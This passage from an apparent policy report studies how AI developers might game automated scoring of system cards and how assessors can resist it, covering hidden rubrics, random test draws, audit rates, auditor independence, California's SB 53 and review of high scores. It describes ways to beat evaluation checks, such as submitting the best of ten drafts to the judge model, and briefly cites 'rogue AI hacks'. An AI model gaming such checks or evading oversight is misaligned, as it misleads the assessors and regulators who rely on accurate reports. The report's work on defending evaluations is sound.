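| 70 (allows for gaming) | 0% | 10% | 4% |

So secrecy helps an assessor that ignored gaming when it set the mark, and hurts one that allowed for it. A low guess is especially harmful at a mark of 70, because even if developers guess 69, every developer that deserves to pass but has an honest score below 70 fails.

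Ghalme and colleagues tested the effect of keeping a lending rule secret, using 20,222 loan records from Prosper, a website where people lend to each other. They built a rule that took gaming into account, then simulated applicants who each guessed the rule from a sample of other people's results. With small samples, secrecy lowered accuracy by about 9 percentage points, and about half of the qualified applicants lost a loan they would have got under a published rule. Secrecy still lowered accuracy by about 4 points when each applicant had seen 4,096 results.

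Real people may respond differently from simulated ones. In the Kenyan experiment, secrecy reduced errors even for the gaming-aware rule, though participants had only a week to work out how the rule set their payments. Ghalme and colleagues also found cases where the "price of opacity" was negative, meaning that secrecy reduced errors.

Keeping a rubric secret also favours whoever has seen the most results. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) describes earlier work in which groups learn a hidden rule from different samples, such as the results of people like themselves, and the differences between the samples lead to unfair outcomes. A large AI company that had received scores for a dozen system cards would know far more about a hidden rubric than a newcomer that had received a score for only one.

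Many assessors would revise a hidden rubric every year and publish the old one. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) models this situation. People can see past rules but not the current one, so they respond to a weighted average of the past rules, in which each rule counts γ times as much as the one that followed it. In the worst case, hiding the current rule multiplies the assessor's mistakes by roughly 1/(1 − γ) in some settings and k in others. The value of 1/(1 − γ) is 2 if γ is 0.5 and 10 if γ is 0.9. The value of k is the largest number of original documents that could all end up as the same final document, and language models probably make it very large.

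The factor k arises because the assessor learns less from a failure when the rule is hidden. A developer that knows the rule and can't pass has no reason to change its document, so the assessor sees the original. A developer that is guessing the rule may rewrite its document and still fail, and the assessor can't tell which of the k possible originals it started from. These are worst-case results for assessors that don't randomise, and they assume that some rule would judge everyone correctly. They don't apply to a rubric that has never been public in any version.

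Even where secrecy improves accuracy, it denies developers fair notice. They can't fill a gap they don't know about or contest a score without knowing the reasons for it. Appeals matter because initial scores are often wrong or incomplete. In the Foundation Model Transparency Index, companies' corrections and additions raised their scores by nearly 10 points. But each time an assessor explains a score, it reveals part of the rubric, so a hidden rubric with a proper appeals process won't stay hidden for long.

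A better compromise is to publish the rubric and the standard of evidence, so that developers still know what they have to disclose, but hide the judge model and its prompt. A developer with the official software could gain about 6 points by publishing the highest-scoring of ten drafts. If it had to test the drafts on a different judge, whose errors had a correlation of 0.5 with those of the official one, the gain would fall to about 3 points (0.5 × 6.2). The protection would be weaker if most judges gave high scores to the same kind of writing, as the research on padding and formatting suggests they do.

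### Choosing tests at random

*Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more selective kind of secrecy for tests of AI models. It assumes an assessor has tests for only some of the abilities that matter. If the assessor publishes a fixed list of tests, developers have reason to improve only on those, and the paper proves that no scoring formula can reliably fix this.

An assessor can keep its list of tests private, wait until the developer has built its model, then draw one test at random and publish the result. The developer then does best by improving its average performance across every test it thinks might come up. Suppose ten kinds of dangerous advice matter and the assessor can test for four. If the developer knows which four, it will work on those, but if it thinks any of the ten could come up, it has reason to work on all of them, including the six the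 assessor can't test for.

Truong and colleagues prove a limit on how far the result can fall short of the ideal:

shortfall ≤ 4 × B × mismatch

B is the largest difference between two models that any test could show. The mismatch is 0 if the developer expects tests in proportion to their importance to society, and 1 if it expects only tests that don't matter. The scheme therefore works best with well-informed developers who overestimate how much the assessor knows.

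The benefit comes from hiding the list, not from drawing topics at random. A developer that knew the four topics would have the same incentive under a random draw as under an average over all four. Random draws from a public list can still save money, because the assessor has to run only a few tests.

A score based on one test is very noisy, but drawing more tests reveals more of the list. For example, suppose there are 400 possible tests and a model's scores on them have a standard deviation of 30 points. The last two columns give the paper's upper limit on how much of the benefit developers can undo by specialising, as a share of the most they could ever undo.

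| Tests drawn each round | Typical error in the score | Limit after 10 rounds | Limit after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 points | 2% | 20% |
| 8 | 11 points | 17% | 67% |
| 32 | 5 points | 44% | 89% |

The assessor can counter the leak by adding tests where incidents or user complaints reveal a gap. Truong and colleagues simulated this using 48 AI models' answers to 13,542 questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of knowledge and reasoning. The harm from specialisation kept growing without new tests, but peaked and then declined when they were added. Results were worst when the assessor revealed many tests and updated them slowly, which is how many benchmarks work by default. HELM, for instance, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years.

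No real developer took part in the simulation. Truong and colleagues also acknowledge that private benchmarks are harder for outsiders to audit. If the answer key to a hidden question is wrong, a company that loses points for it may never find out.

An assessor can also randomise the scoring rule. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (Hutton, Melrod and Shao, 2026) studies assessors that draw a rule at random and reveal it before people respond. It cites an earlier proof that revealing the draw is better, because an assessor that hides it may never reduce its error rate to that of the best fixed rule.

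One method usually picks a rule at random from those that fit the evidence so far, but occasionally accepts everyone. When everyone passes, no one has a reason to alter a document, so the assessor sees honest documents and can discard the rules that would have misjudged them. The method accepts everyone in a fraction √(log n / T) of rounds, where n is the number of candidate rules and T is the number of documents. Its expected number of mistakes grows as √(T log n).

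With 1,000 candidate rules and 1,000 documents, the assessor would accept everyone about 8% of the time and make about 83 mistakes, ignoring constant factors. Trying each rule until it fails could lead to nearly 1,000 mistakes. But with only 50 documents, the assessor would have to accept everyone 37% of the time, which no safety regulator would do. The advantage of randomising disappears over very long runs, and the method only works if the assessor learns the correct verdict each time. A voluntary index could use the same basic idea by announcing that a certain item won't count this year, then seeing how developers write about it when it earns no points.

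Truong and colleagues recommend hiding the random draw because they assume, in their benchmark paper, that any response from a developer makes its model better at something. Hutton and colleagues recommend revealing the draw because they assume that true quality is fixed and every response is gaming. An assessor could reasonably follow both recommendations by keeping its test questions private and publishing its rules for scoring documents.

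### How many claims to audit

Random selection also suits audits, since checking every claim in a 200-page system card would be expensive. Suppose a developer gains 10 units from an overclaim, such as describing a cursory test as a thorough one. An audit catches the overclaim 80% of the time, and a developer that is caught loses the gain and pays a fine of 50. If the assessor audits a share p of claims, then

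expected payoff = 10 × (1 − 0.8p) − 50 × 0.8p = 10 − 48p

This reaches zero when p is 10/48, or 20.8%. Overclaiming therefore stops paying once the assessor audits at least 21% of claims, as long as the developer can't predict which ones. In general,

audit rate needed = gain / (detection rate × (gain + fine))

| Case | Share of claims to audit |
|---|---|
| Original example | 21% |
| Audits catch 40% of overclaims | 42% |
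| The fine is 5 | 83% |
| The fine is 2 | Auditing every claim isn't enough |
| Audits catch 10% of overclaims | Auditing every claim isn't enough |

Vague claims are the biggest problem for this calculation, because an audit can rarely prove them false. Audits could even lead developers to replace precise claims with vague ones. The assessor can prevent this by giving vague claims no points.

Audits can also penalize honest developers by mistake. Suppose audits wrongly condemn 5% of the honest claims they check, and the fine is 50 units per claim. A developer with 40 honest claims in its card, 21% of them audited, would expect to lose 21 units (40 × 0.21 × 0.05 × 50). It could reduce that loss by making fewer claims, so an audit scheme with large fines will discourage disclosure unless it has a good appeals process.

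### What auditors need to see

The detection rate depends on what the auditor can examine. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" for audits of leading developers. Its cost figures are the team's own loose estimates.

| Level | Access | Cost | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few weeks or months of testing one system from outside, with limited internal information | $300,000 to $600,000 | Gaps between documents and practice |
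| 2 | Months of work, with internal documents, samples of test logs and staff interviews | $1 million or more | Problems in areas not sampled, and sophisticated fraud |
| 3 | Years of monitoring, with full access to models and decisions | Several million dollars a year | Tampering with the monitoring itself |
| 4 | Continuous verification, including hardware checks and surprise inspections | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new ways of evading checks |

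Auditors at the lowest level take much of what the company tells them at face value. Level 2 is the first level at which auditors can detect cherry-picked results, because they rerun a sample of the company's own tests. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, and said in January 2026 that levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible.

A more expensive audit can deter overclaiming at a lower overall cost if it catches enough additional overclaims, because fewer models need to be audited. Suppose a level 1 audit costs $450,000 and catches 30% of overclaims, while a level 2 audit costs $1 million and catches 80%. With the gain and fine from the earlier example, the assessor would have to audit 56% of models at level 1 or 21% at level 2. This would cost an average of $250,000 per model released at level 1 and about $208,000 at level 2. The detection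 rates are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones.

An accurate audit of one system can also give a misleading picture of the company. Developers run many models at once, including internal ones with fewer restrictions, and a company could offer its best-behaved product for inspection. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to assess the whole company. They also want auditors to draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without good reason.

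### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

An auditor that depends on a company for future work has a reason to be lenient. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, measured this problem in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants hired and paid their own pollution auditors. Technicians took new readings at the same places, usually within a few weeks of the auditors. In the ordinary system, 29% of audits falsely reported that a reading met the legal standard, and many of the false readings were just below the limit. Plants often paid less for an audit than the measurements would have cost.

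On paper, the system already limited auditors to three years in a row at the same plant, and they could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports. For a randomly chosen half of the 473 plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had technicians recheck 20% of readings without warning. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

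False reports of compliance fell by 80%. The plants also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest ones cut pollution the most. Better checking therefore changed the plants' behavior as well as the reports, which no study has yet shown for AI developers. Because the researchers introduced the changes together, the experiment can't show which one mattered most. The experiment also had a clear physical quantity to remeasure, and the regulator could close a plant that broke the rules.

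AI auditors may find it harder to stay independent because they have so few potential clients. Brundage and colleagues mention rules in other fields that limit a single client to 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees, and doubt that a firm auditing only leading AI developers could stay within those limits. They want lead auditors to hold no direct shares in the companies they audit, and call for progress by the end of 2026 towards payment models that don't make auditors financially dependent on those companies. A regulator could collect a fee from every developer and assign the auditors, as the researchers did in Gujarat. It could also have a second team repeat a fifth of the audit work.

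### Penalties for misleading statements

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, prohibits developers of the most computationally intensive AI models from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk or how they manage it (archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also not mislead people about whether they follow their own safety framework. The act exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

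Developers may publish the act's required safety information in a system card, and the ban covers statements made there. It therefore reaches further than the EU AI Act's clause on misleading information, which concerns replies to the Commission's requests. The word "misleading" should also cover some selective disclosure, such as reporting a reassuring test result without the caveat that undermines it.

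The penalty is small. Only the state's attorney general can sue, and developers above the revenue threshold face a maximum of $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for any of them. If an audit catches 80% of misleading statements and the developer keeps whatever it gained, the expected penalty per misleading statement is at most $800,000 when every statement is audited and $168,000 when 21% are. By comparison, the EU's limit of 3% of worldwide turnover would be €300 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion.

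Legislators had considered a stronger law. An earlier version required annual third-party audits from 2030, according to a California Assembly committee analysis, but the final act does not. A later California Legislature analysis lists amendments that added the good-faith exemption and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

Large developers can also face a penalty for breaking their own safety frameworks. This makes their specific promises more credible, but gives them a reason to promise little.

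*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the act as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while government bodies verify their claims, and says California still has to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment. New York and Illinois have also passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

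Enforcement so far has followed security incidents. In September 2026, California subpoenaed OpenAI in an investigation of an incident involving Hugging Face (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 15 November, the attorney general sued the company. The California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses OpenAI of having "misled and endangered the public" by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

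The lawsuit does not show that SB 53 deters misleading system cards. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that the act did not cover the OpenAI hack. The act's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic damage. As of early December 2026, no developer appears to have paid a penalty for a misleading system card under SB 53 or the EU AI Act, and the Commission had not opened formal proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic.

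### Requiring evidence for each claim

An assessor without legal powers can still decide what earns points. It could give credit only for claims that come with something to check, such as a dated test log, the number of runs or the name of an outside tester who will confirm the result. This would make false claims easier to catch. If the detection rate rose from 40% to 80% as a result, the assessor in the deterrence example could cut its audit rate from 42% to 21%.

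Evidence for the claims in a card doesn't reveal the tests that the developer left out. Registering tests in advance would help. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors record their questions, measures and criteria for success before they see any results. If developers did the same, an assessor would notice if a company registered six tests and reported four. A company could still run tests privately and register only those it expected to pass, so an auditor would need to compare the register with a sample of the company's internal logs.

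Some evidence, such as detailed questions about biological weapons, is too dangerous or commercially sensitive to publish. SB 53 lets developers redact such material from the documents it requires, but they must describe and justify the redaction where possible and keep the full version for five years. An auditor bound by confidentiality could inspect that version. Record-keeping would burden small developers more than large ones, although dated logs help any company keep track of what it tested.

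### Human review of high scores

Gaming raises scores, so gamed documents should be more common among high scorers. Suppose 20 of 50 system cards pass, 5 of them only because of gaming, and an assessor's staff have time to read 10. If they choose at random from all 50, they will read one gamed card on average, compared with 2.5 if they choose from the 20 that passed.

Reviewing only high scores would not help a careful developer who scored low because of plain writing. An assessor therefore also needs an appeals process, which such a developer has a reason to use. Appeals alone would miss scores that are too high, because no company complains about those.

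The chance of a review could rise gradually with a card's automated score. The assessor should avoid a fixed threshold, because if staff read every card that scored above 80, a developer could aim for 79. Cards just above a pass mark could get extra attention, since the European bank's manipulated loan applications were concentrated just above the bank's pass mark. Reviewers should grade a card before they see its automated score, so that the score doesn't influence them.

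Nobody seems to have tested human review of high scores as a defence against gaming. An expert reader should notice padding, or a long section on deception that never gives a result, but would need the company's records to discover a test that the company ran but did not report.
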